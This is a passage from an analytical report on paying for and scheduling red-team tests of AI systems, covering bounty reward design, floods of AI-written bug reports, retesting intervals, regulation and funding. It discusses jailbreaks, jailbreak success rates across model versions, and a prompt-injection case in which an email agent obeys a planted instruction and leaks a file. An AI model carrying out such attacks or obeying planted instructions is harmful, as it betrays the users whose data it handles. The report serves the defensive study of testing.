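Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted a report before rewards increased, from newcomers, who first submitted one afterward. Veterans found fewer vulnerabilities in total than before, which is normal because some researchers leave in any six-month period. But they found more in the most sensitive products and wrote more exceptional reports. The higher rewards seem to have changed what veterans looked for.

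Newcomers accounted for more of the findings than in either of the two comparable six-month periods. The number of people joining each month barely changed, and most of them never found anything. The difference came from a small group of very productive newcomers, few of whom had moved from Google's other programs.

By late 2025, discoveries in the most sensitive products had begun to decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining flaws may have become harder to find after the burst of discoveries in 2024. They don't try to measure the effect of rewards after December 2024, because AI tools were spreading and competitors were raising their own rewards.

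An earlier study by Sridhar and Ng, covering more than 3,800 program-months on HackerOne, also found that the typical program gets few additional reports when it pays more.

### What carries over to AI flaws

An AI developer could probably redirect skilled testers in the same way, by paying much more for the flaws it most wants to know about. Attracting new talent may be harder. The bounties that pay $35,000 or $50,000 for a universal jailbreak admit only approved applicants, so the money can bring in skilled newcomers only if their applications are accepted.

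Google's count also relied on its engineers recognizing when two reports had the same cause. Without a similar check, an AI developer that doubled its payment for each successful attack might get twice as many successes from the same few flaws. It would then measure a high elasticity even though it had learned almost nothing new about its model.

Because AI systems' outputs can vary randomly, a larger reward can increase the number of reports simply by making it worthwhile to repeat an attack more times. Ordinary software seldom has this problem. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries and each try costs five cents. A success then costs $50 on average, so a $250 reward makes the attack worth repeating. Raising the reward to $1,000 makes it worthwhile to repeat an attack that works once in 10,000 tries, at an average cost of $500 per success. A developer can prevent this by requiring a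 minimum success rate, as OpenAI does, but that also excludes rare failures that matter at scale.

### Five ways to pay a tester

Suppose the freelance researcher who tested the email agent chooses her work purely by expected pay. She estimates that 40 hours of searching would give her a 2% chance of a $50,000 prize, which is worth $1,000 on average, or $25 an hour. If she could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, the search would pay as well only if the prize were $200,000 or her chance of winning were 8%. With a 2% chance per search, she would still have a 36% chance of earning nothing after 50 searches, a full year's work.

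The table compares this prize with other rules, using invented but plausible figures.

| Rule, for 40 hours' work | Expected pay | Per hour | Chance of no pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 prize with no rivals | $1,000 | $25 | 98% |
| Same prize, first finder only, 50 equal testers | $636 | $16 | 99% |
| $500 per distinct flaw, five expected | $2,500 | $63 | 1% |
| By severity: 50% chance of $1,000, 5% chance of $10,000 | $1,000 | $25 | 45% |
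| $50,000 prize plus 20% chance of $5,000 for getting halfway | $2,000 | $50 | 80% |
| $100 an hour whatever the result | $4,000 | $100 | 0% |

When only the first finder gets paid, a researcher has reason to avoid crowded programs and report quickly. Quick reports help the developer, but the researcher has little reason to investigate a finding thoroughly while a rival might report it first. Together, the 50 testers in the table have a 64% chance of finding something, and the developer pays at most one reward for 2,000 hours of searching, which is why prizes look so cheap to the people who offer them.

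Paying researchers for each distinct flaw encourages them to look for easy ones. A researcher reports the flaws she can find quickly, then moves to another program when further searching earns her less. She also has a reason to report one flaw as several, though fixing the first and rerunning her other attacks would reveal some of the duplicates.

A tester paid by severity weighs every reward on the schedule against her chance of earning it, as Google's veterans seem to have done. But she may also delay reporting a flaw while she tries to show that it is more serious. Suppose she has a medium flaw worth $1,000 and a 20% chance of turning it into a $10,000 one with two more weeks' work. Waiting raises its expected value to $2,800, so, ignoring the value of her time, she does better to wait unless the chance of a rival reporting it first is above 64%. The flaw stays open while she waits. A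 developer could reduce the delay by paying for the first report at once and adding the difference if she later shows that the flaw is worse.

A prize for partial success adds $1,000 to her expected pay in this example. Doubling the main prize would add the same amount, but she would still go unpaid 98% of the time. The developer also learns about near misses, so it could fix a weakness before anyone completes the attack. Once she is halfway, she has a 10% chance of finishing, worth $5,000 in expected pay, so she should carry on if the rest will take less than about 50 hours at her usual rate. However, the halfway mark may not measure real progress, since answering five easy questions out of ten might not help anyone answer the other five.

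Hourly pay removes the researcher's financial risk and makes it reasonable to search a system that probably has nothing left to find. It also produces a record of hours, without which a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. But at $100 an hour, with a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, the developer can expect to pay $200,000 for each one. The researcher's only financial reason to hurry or try anything difficult is wanting to be hired again. A bonus for findings would help, if it is small enough that she still checks the unpromising areas she is paid to cover.

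### When a report costs almost nothing

All these calculations assume that searching takes the researcher's time. Suppose instead that an AI tool can write a plausible report for $1. With a reward of $500, sending these reports is profitable if more than one in 500 earns payment. If each takes half an hour to check at $100 an hour, a developer who rewards one report in 500 spends $25,000 on checking for every $500 reward. Raising the reward to $5,000 makes sending reports profitable even if only slightly more than one in 5,000 earns payment. So a higher reward can lower the average quality of reports even while it attracts better researchers.

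The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began offering rewards through HackerOne in April 2019. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5% by 2025. The rewards stopped on January 31, 2026, as daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

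By April, after ending its bounty, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, although removing the money should have reduced the number. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%. Together, those figures mean that people were reporting roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities without pay. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but better AI models arrived at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

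Good reports were a heavier burden on curl than bad ones. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, estimated in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that assessing one issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. The fix is usually quick after that. Duplicates are common because several people run the same tools. By October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week*, about ten new reports were arriving each day. The project responded by making low and medium severity reports public, so that volunteers can help, and keeping only the most serious private.

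On October 1, 2026, Google went further and stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. This bounty program, one of the two comparison programs in the reward study, had paid rewards of $100 to $31,337. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports of attacks on its software supply chain and expects to give an update on the program in early 2027.

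### Noise or real findings?

Others blame the flood of reports on real findings. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reported that the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, said Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models had found inside and outside the company. When the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source software, paused its payments, HackerOne attributed the pause to findings outgrowing open-source projects' capacity to deal with them, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

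Part of this disagreement is about what counts as valid. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it rated low severity (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). On daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers judged that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created a vulnerability. Under a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities, 89% of the batch would be invalid, but an engineer who wants to fix defects would find 91% of it useful.

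Google had made a similar complaint in March. Some AI-written reports described imaginary bugs, but others described real coding mistakes in places an attacker could never reach.

The mix also differs between programs. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company had paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since 2017, about 19%, so most reports earned nothing even before AI. Sophos expects both invalid reports and real findings to increase. One invented submission was so vivid that Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it.

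### Does it help to make reporting harder?

Many programs now make researchers do more before they can submit a report. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, used a mathematical model to test whether this benefits the company receiving the reports. They call the added burden "friction", whether it is money, time or the loss of anonymity.

In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe vulnerabilities, and the company pays only the first researcher to report each one. Researchers bear the friction but attackers don't, because attackers never file reports. Researchers keep joining until the expected payoff from taking part, after the cost of searching, just equals the friction. More friction therefore means fewer researchers. The company's cost is

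breach damage + bounties + β × (researchers' total search effort),

where β represents the cost of processing the reports that a unit of effort generates. Fewer researchers means fewer reports to process but more vulnerabilities that attackers find first.

In the main example, increasing friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. The costs are in the model's own units, not dollars.

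| β | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

Friction raises the company's cost when β is below about 0.21 and lowers it when β is above that. The threshold rises with the damage from a breach, so the companies that a breach would hurt most are the least likely to benefit from friction. The harm can also be hard to notice. Each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and succeeds more often, so averages per researcher improve while the company becomes less safe.

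These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it can adjust the bounty freely, friction never helps in the main example, because the company can discourage researchers more cheaply by offering less.

As Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, their model contains no worthless reports, so it omits the main reason for having friction, which is to stop them. The main example also assumes that attackers win most races. With more realistic odds, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and friction would help a company with β at 0.2. Losing researchers also does less damage if they and attackers look for different vulnerabilities, which may often be the case.

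A company can still use one of the paper's tests without knowing β. The rules have helped if they save more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose they save $60,000 and the company loses two such reports. The rules were worth it if a breach costs $25,000, but the test is inconclusive if a breach costs $1 million, because attackers may never find those two vulnerabilities.

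### Whom each rule keeps out

Most of the rules in this table come from the survey of platforms by Oyama and colleagues. Automated triage is a proposal from Sophos.

| Rule | Example | Intended target | Who else may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | People who send many speculative reports | People with little money or no ordinary bank account |
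| Reputation limit | Node.js blocks newcomers without a track record | Throwaway accounts | Skilled newcomers |
| Proof requirement | GitHub wants a working demonstration | People who haven't tested their claims | People who can't prove the harm without causing it |
| Automated triage | Software replays each report on a clean copy of the product | Reports that don't reproduce | People whose finding needs an unusual set-up |

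Deposits discourage low-quality reports by making rejection expensive. With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit that the platform keeps after every rejection, a report that costs $1 to produce is worth sending only if its chance of success is above 9%, compared with 0.2% without the deposit. That would stop most spam, but not reports from a tool as accurate as Anthropic's scanner was on curl, where 11% of its claims held up. Cantina refunds deposits on reports rejected in good faith, which protects honest researchers if the staff can tell honest mistakes from careless ones.

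Reputation limits look riskier given the Google study, where a few strong newcomers accounted for much of the improvement. Quotas can block even established teams. Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open, with a 30-day wait for anyone who reaches the limit. According to TechSpot, this limit initially blocked Bynario, a seven-person security company that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks. One of the blocked findings was reportedly worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple lets researchers request a higher quota, which is a sensible exception if it answers the requests promptly.

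Proof requirements are spreading fastest. Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than what is needed to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. AI-assisted researchers can meet this standard as easily as anyone else, because their tools can write the demonstration too. Anthropic's batch of reports for curl included demonstrations, but most of the findings had no security importance. Proof requirements can also be too strict. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted evidence that the company could have obtained only by using the keys in an attack. A tester who gets a model to give weapons instructions has the same problem, because she can't lawfully show that the instructions work.

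Automated triage is the most promising of the four for AI flaws. In the model by Oyama and colleagues, a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than any barrier to taking part, because it saves the same work without driving researchers away. It is hard to build a filter that seldom rejects a real finding. With a hosted AI model, replaying an attack 100 times may cost a few dollars, and a machine can do it before any person reads the report. Even an attack that works only 10% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once. A person would still have to judge whether the result matters and whether someone has already reported the flaw.

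## How often should a deployed system be tested again?

A company can retest an AI system when something changes, at fixed intervals, or continuously. Tests after a change catch problems that the change introduced, ideally before they reach users. Tests at fixed intervals catch problems from changes that nobody noticed, such as a supplier's unannounced update. Continuous testing, through an open bounty or daily automated attacks, can find a flaw within days of its appearing, but it rarely covers the whole system at once. A company whose agent can read private mail probably needs all three.

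A pass before launch is often unreliable. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites repeated surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of the businesses that test before deployment, roughly 42% to 52% had released an AI agent or feature in the past year that passed its tests and later failed. In the October survey, about half of these failures reached customers. The surveys count failures of all kinds, so they don't show how many involved an attack.

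### Which changes call for a new test?

A change seldom makes every old result useless. The table shows what each kind of change affects.

| Change | Results that become unreliable | Results that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Success rates for all attacks, including those that an earlier fix stopped | The harm a successful attack could do, if the tools and permissions are the same |
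| Instructions | Refusals and cautious behavior that depended on the old wording | Tests of separate filters |
| Tools | Attacks that use the new tool, alone or with older ones | Attacks that don't involve the new tool |
| Permissions | Severity ratings | Success rates for actions the agent could already take |
| Data sources | The list of places where an attacker can plant text, and of data that could leak | Attacks through the old sources |
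| Safeguards | Success rates for the whole product, and refusals of harmless requests | Tests of the model alone |
| Newly published attack | Any claim that the system resists attacks of that kind | Success rates for older attacks |

New permissions can make a minor flaw serious, and they are easy to overlook, so a company should review its old minor findings whenever it gives an agent new permissions. Suppose testers got the email agent to obey a planted instruction when it could only read mail, and the company rated the flaw minor. If the company later lets the agent send mail, the same attack can leak a file, even though its success rate hasn't changed.

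A new model affects more test results than any other change, and technology leaders interviewed for Murphy's *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (2026) urge companies to retest when they get one. Newer models usually resist attack better. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model, especially within a family. But a company can't assume that any particular update will improve resistance. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found meaningful differences even between dated versions of the same OpenAI model.

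*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* has since added Claude Fable 5.1 to its tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 5.76% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newest, Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from single-attempt attacks that reword a request persuasively, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. However, a newer model wrote the attacks in the Fable 5.1 tests, so the increase may reflect a stronger attacker as well as a weaker target. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much each contributed.

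Test designers can create the same confusion. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. The models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed between editions, and the benchmark's documentation warns against reading the smaller figure as an improvement. The company with the email agent should repeat a fixed core of tests every time and run any new attacks on both the old and new versions of the agent.

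Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Sending the same small set of test messages every day, and scoring the replies in the same way, could reveal such a change. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends tracking an agent's patterns of behavior and interaction over time, as well as its technical performance. An unexplained shift in either should prompt a new round of testing.

### How long does a flaw stay open?

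Updates and new uses keep introducing flaws, so the company needs to know how long each flaw will last. Suppose flaws arrive at random times and the company tests every T months. Each test finds any given flaw with probability p, regardless of earlier results, and the company immediately fixes what it finds.

A new flaw waits T/2 months on average for the next test. The average number of tests needed to find it is 1/p, so it survives 1/p - 1 tests before the one that finds it, and each of those adds T months. The average time it stays open is therefore

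T/2 + T(1/p - 1) = T(1/p - 1/2).

| Interval between tests | Average months open, p = 0.5 | Average months open, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 18.0 | 7.3 |

A quarterly test that finds 90% of flaws does almost as well as a monthly test that finds half of them. To match the quarterly test, the company would need to run the weaker one about every five weeks, which is nearly ten times a year instead of four. The better test is therefore cheaper overall if each run costs less than about 2.5 times as much as a run of the weaker one.

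The same formula applies to continuous search. If testers find each flaw at a rate of r per month, as in the earlier discovery curves, a flaw stays open for 1/r months on average. A monthly test with p = 0.5 is about as good as a continuous search with r = 0.67, since both leave a flaw open for about 1.5 months on average.

### What interval is worth paying for?

More frequent testing costs more but leaves flaws open for less time. Let c be the cost of one test, a the number of new flaws per month, and h the harm that one open flaw does in a month. The number of flaws open at any time averages a multiplied by the time each stays open, so the total cost per month is

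c/T + a × h × T(1/p - 1/2).

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √[c / (a × h × (1/p - 1/2))].

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test costs $60,000, a new flaw arrives every two months (a = 0.5), each open flaw does $20,000 of harm a month, and a test finds half the flaws. The best interval is then √(60,000/15,000), or two months.

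| Interval | Testing per month | Expected harm per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 months | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 3 months | $20,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 |
| 6 months | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 12 months | $5,000 | $180,000 | $185,000 |

The company can't know a or h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in either one. If the company guesses that flaws do a quarter of the harm they really do, it will test every four months instead of two, and its total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. Much larger errors add far more to the total cost, as the last row shows.

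### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula leaves out repair time. If a fix takes R months, every flaw stays open R months longer, however often the company tests. With a four-month repair time, testing every month instead of every two months cuts the average exposure from 7 months to 5.5. Keeping the two-month schedule and halving the repair time would cut it to 5 months. In the example, that would reduce expected harm by $20,000 a month without the cost of extra tests.

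**Repeated blind spots.** Two tests by the same team with the same tools are likely to miss the same flaws. Suppose the team always finds half the kinds of flaw and never finds the other half. Then p is still 0.5 for a flaw picked at random, but after two years six of the 12 new flaws are still open, and weekly testing would not have found them. If tests were independent, as the formula assumes, testing every two months would leave an average of 1.5 flaws open at any time. Changing the testers or their methods may therefore do more good than testing more often.

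Updates introduce flaws in batches. If every flaw arrives with an update and the company tests just before each release, the flaws that the test finds never reach users. If updates and tests both happen every two months and each test has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw (p = 0.5), this timing cuts the average exposure from three months to two without any extra testing.

**Adaptive attackers.** An attacker may need months to discover a flaw and then exploit it heavily, so the sixth month of exposure could do far more harm than the first. The company should then care most about long-lived flaws. With p = 0.5, 12.5% of flaws last more than six months under two-monthly tests, but only 1.6% do under monthly tests. Halving the interval therefore cuts the number of these flaws to an eighth, a much larger benefit than the formula gives.

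**Catastrophic harm.** Suppose an open flaw has a 1% chance each month of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a month, and with the other numbers unchanged the formula gives a $60,000 test every 21 hours, which no expert team could do. An average also makes little sense for irreversible harm, since later savings can't compensate for it. A developer in this position should restrict access or hold back the dangerous capability until its safeguards are strong enough, and should search for flaws continuously after release.

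Thorough tests also take time. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days, or about a month, is appropriate for most evaluations. A team on a monthly schedule would be testing constantly, and the product might change before the tests were finished.

### What developers and regulators do

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers' safety policies typically provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. These evaluations often measure what a model could help someone do, which is different from how easily an attacker can break its safeguards.

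Anthropic's experience shows the trade-off between frequency and quality. Its original policy called for evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round in 2024 finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the exposure formula, doubling the interval doesn't increase exposure if p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Anthropic didn't publish anything like p, so outsiders can't check whether the extra time improved the tests enough to make up for the longer interval.

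Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The policy also allows extra updates about individual models between reports. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, since independent review applies only in narrow circumstances.

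The EU has the most detailed rules. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", so it wouldn't cover the company that merely uses a model in its email agent. It combines three kinds of testing:

- Developers run light, often automated, evaluations at trigger points that they choose, such as a date, an amount of training or a change in who has access.
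- They repeat the full risk assessment when they have reason to think their old safety case no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, new uses, a serious incident involving a similar model, and better testing methods. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before release.
- They update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months.

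Developers can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. They can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and connections haven't changed. That exemption looks risky, because a new attack can invalidate an old result even if the model stays the same. The code partly deals with this by requiring an update when new developments seriously undermine earlier evaluations. But this only works if the developer notices the new attack and accepts that it matters, whereas a fixed date would require the developer to check for new attacks.

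The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

US and UK guidance is looser. NIST, the US standards institute, advises regular testing while a system is in operation in its voluntary risk management framework. Under the UK government's 2025 code on AI cybersecurity, also voluntary, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Neither document sets a fixed interval between tests. Williams and Freund note that California's SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, though a developer could file a report without running new attacks.

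Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests that companies deploying AI agents test high-risk ones every quarter and the rest every six months, with extra tests after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. It also suggests that each round include the original attacks and any developed since. Microsoft sells software that schedules these tests, and it gives no data to support the intervals. If each quarterly scan found half of the flaws present, a flaw in a high-risk agent would go undetected for 4.5 months on average, which seems long for an agent that can send a company's files to people outside it.

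Dziemian and colleagues also chose a quarterly schedule. They plan to repeat their prompt injection competition with new scenarios and the latest models each time, because fixed benchmarks soon contain only outdated attacks. New scenarios keep the competition useful to developers, but they will make it hard to compare success rates between quarters unless the organizers keep some of the old scenarios.

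### How banks and payment companies do it

Finance has had mandatory security testing for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to test critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes or incidents, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Companies that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Article 26 lets regulators ask for these attacks more or less often, depending on the company's risk (Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*).

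Businesses that handle payment cards follow an industry standard called PCI DSS, which sets a different interval for each kind of test:

| Test | Minimum frequency | Also after a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vulnerability scan | Every 3 months | Not specified here |
| Test of the barriers around card data (service providers) | Every 6 months | Yes |
| Penetration test | Every 12 months | Yes, if significant |

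The scan interval comes from Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*, the rule on barriers from the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), and the penetration test rule from WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*.

The cost formula supports this kind of layering. If scans and penetration tests were equally good at finding the same flaws, a penetration test would have to cost 16 times as much as a scan to justify an interval four times as long. In practice they find different flaws, so a company needs both.

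AI developers could copy the layers and the triggers, but a yearly interval would be too long. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. A company that tested every January and always used OpenAI's newest model would have switched to all three between tests. DORA's rule on independent testers may be the more useful lesson. Companies that use their own staff for simulated attacks must hire outsiders for every third test, which reduces the risk that testers keep missing the same weaknesses.

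### A schedule for three kinds of system

The intervals below are judgments based on the formula and its weaknesses, because nobody has good measurements of p, a or h for AI systems.

| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with account access | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release or a change | Replay old jailbreaks and try new ones | Do the same, and attack every route by which outside text reaches the agent | Test thoroughly, including compressed copies and copies without refusal training |
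| Fixed interval | Expert test every 6 months | Expert test every 2 months | New tests every 6 months while many people use it |
| Continuous search | Bounty for universal jailbreaks in dangerous subjects | Daily automated attacks on a copy with fake accounts, plus a bounty | Watch for new attacks and modified copies |
| After a newly published attack | Test within a week | Test within a day or two, and suspend risky permissions meanwhile | Test, warn users and improve the next release |

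A flaw in an ordinary chatbot usually does less harm than one in an agent, because the chatbot can only produce words. If the harm is a tenth as large, the best interval between tests in the example rises from two months to just over six. A chatbot that knows enough to help with biological weapons is an exception, and its developer should search for universal jailbreaks continuously.

The company with the email agent would follow the middle column. If the supplier changes the model every few weeks, the company can't test every update thoroughly, so it should ask for a version that stays fixed until the tests are finished. Suspending a permission is an easy precaution. If a new attack makes agents forward files, the company can turn off forwarding for two days and let staff send files themselves.

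A developer can't repair open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, so the test before release matters much more than it does for a hosted model, and it should cover the changes users are likely to make to the model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety behavior, as can compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Chasing Shadows* tested open models at several levels of compression, and the most heavily compressed ones, at two or three bits per number, appeared more vulnerable to attack. Anyone who compresses or retrains an open-weight model should treat the result as a new model and test it again.

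### Old versions still in use

Testers tend to move on to the newest model before users do. OpenAI, for example, dropped GPT-5.5 from its biology bounty after July 27, 2026. The EU code asks developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable version, and the six-monthly updates it asks for apply only to the most capable models. The code's definition of a model includes widely used versions, though, so developers can't ignore an old version altogether.

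The *JailMeter* results suggest that old versions are often easier to attack. They may become even easier to attack after a new release if attackers learn from the announcement which weaknesses the developer has fixed.

A developer can test old versions with fairly little extra work by running every attack that succeeds against the new version on all the others still in use. Experts can test old versions less often. If an old version has a quarter of the users and its flaws do a quarter of the total harm, the formula doubles the interval between expert tests from two months to four. To do any of this, the developer needs a list of the versions people still use and the date each was last tested.

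### When can testing stop?

A long period without finding new flaws is a reason to test less often, but not to stop. In the earlier example, where a new flaw appears every two months, the company should find about six flaws a year once its backlog has settled. If it finds none in a year, the assumed arrival rate was almost certainly too high. By the calculation used for safeguard trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is three flaws a year, or 0.25 a month. Using that rate in the cost formula lengthens the best interval between tests from two months to 2.8 months.

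Even that small relaxation is justified only if the testers searched as hard and as well as before. The company should go back to the shorter interval after any major change.

Testing should continue until the system is retired. The EU code defines monitoring after release as lasting until the developer withdraws the model from the market. The company can stop testing the email agent once it has shut the agent down, cancelled its access to every account and checked that no other program still calls it. Removing a button from the staff's screens is not enough, because an attacker can still reach the agent if it has a password and processes incoming mail.

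An open-weight model has no such date, because copies may keep running after the developer withdraws it. The developer could reasonably stop scheduled tests when few people use the model, but it should keep accepting reports and publish warnings about serious flaws. Businesses that still run a copy would then have to test it themselves until they switch it off.

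## Who should pay for continuing tests?

Developers have reason to test their own models less than everyone else would like. They pay to find and fix the flaws, and they are embarrassed if the results become public, but much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on other people. When an email agent leaks a file, the customer suffers first, and when a chatbot helps somebody build a weapon, the victims may never have used the product.

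Shared flaws make this worse. Suppose three developers' models have the same flaw, and attackers will eventually use it to do $100,000 of damage through each model. Each developer bears $30,000 of that, in refunds and lost customers, and users and strangers bear the other $70,000. A test that would find the flaw costs $60,000. It would prevent $300,000 of damage, but no developer would pay for it alone to save $30,000, and each would rather wait for a rival to find the flaw and then copy the fix. If they split the cost, each pays $20,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. But if publishing the result costs each of them another $15,000 in bad press, each loses $5,000 by sharing the test.

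Developers have more reason to pay for tests themselves when the victims of a failure are paying customers, who can leave. A developer of email agents bears more of the harm from prompt injection than from a jailbreak whose victims are strangers, so the case for outside funding is strongest for tests of severe misuse.

Whoever pays usually gets some control over the work. The table gives the likely arrangement for each source of money.

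| Who pays | Who chooses the targets | Who owns the findings | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Business using the agent | The business, within its supplier's terms | The business | The business, or a supplier that refuses permission |
| Fund shared by developers | The fund's managers | Depends on the grant | Contributors, by not renewing |
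| Government institute | The institute | The institute, subject to its agreements with developers | Politicians, or a developer that withholds access |
| Philanthropy | The testing group, within its grant | The testing group | The donor, when the grant ends |
| Insurer or large customer | Whoever writes the requirement | Usually the company under test | Whoever wrote the requirement |

### The developer and its business customers

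The developer should pay first. It earns money from the model, can give testers the most access, and is usually the only party that can retrain it. If the developer has to pay for repairs, it also has a reason to build models that need fewer of them.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will work with its staff to attack OpenAI's systems using OpenAI's models. The announcement does not include a budget. Pogorelec describes a separate OpenAI effort called the Defense Factory, in which staff use OpenAI's AI to search for vulnerabilities, then reproduce them and check that the fixes work. Both efforts concern the security of OpenAI's software and platforms, so they don't replace testing what its models can be prompted to do.

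The business that deploys an agent should pay to test the tools and permissions it gives that agent. Only the company with the email agent knows which inboxes the agent can open and what it may send, and its supplier can't test settings it never sees. But the company can't retrain the model, and it would be wasteful for a thousand customers each to test the same one. A sensible contract would therefore have the customer test its own setup, and the supplier test the model and share the relevant results.

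### A fund shared by developers

Sharing the cost solves the problem of the three developers with one flaw, if they can agree on what to publish. The closest real example is the AI Safety Fund, which supports safety research and independent evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the funders as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with support from Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two other foundations. They contributed a little over $10 million in total. Over the three years since late 2023, that is about $3.4 million a year for research of many kinds.

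The Meridian Institute, an independent organization, ran the fund at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then. The same four developers founded the forum, so their own association now runs the fund. The fund has made two rounds of grants and is reserving its remaining money for narrow research projects. A permanent testing fund would need yearly contributions and managers whom the contributors couldn't easily replace.

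### What prize money leaves out

Developers also share costs when they sponsor competitions. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the 2026 prompt injection competition, which had a prize pool of $40,000. That is 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attack. If each attempt took two minutes of a participant's time, the participants worked about 9,000 hours for an average of $4.42 an hour. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost about $900,000.

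The prize pool also excludes the cost of building 41 scenarios, running 13 models, and judging and analyzing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues don't give a figure for these costs, so the total is unknown, but $40,000 was probably a small part of it.

The sponsors, which included the institute and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, also helped design the scenarios. Developers that took part received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, while the UK and US institutes received all the attacks. This is a reasonable compromise because it prevents rivals from getting working attacks on each other's closed models and lets two public bodies see which flaws the models share.

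Prizes have since grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the company's October competition, which offered $300,000. Gray Swan also has to build simulated environments, attack them itself to check that agents can't escape, and monitor what the agents do.

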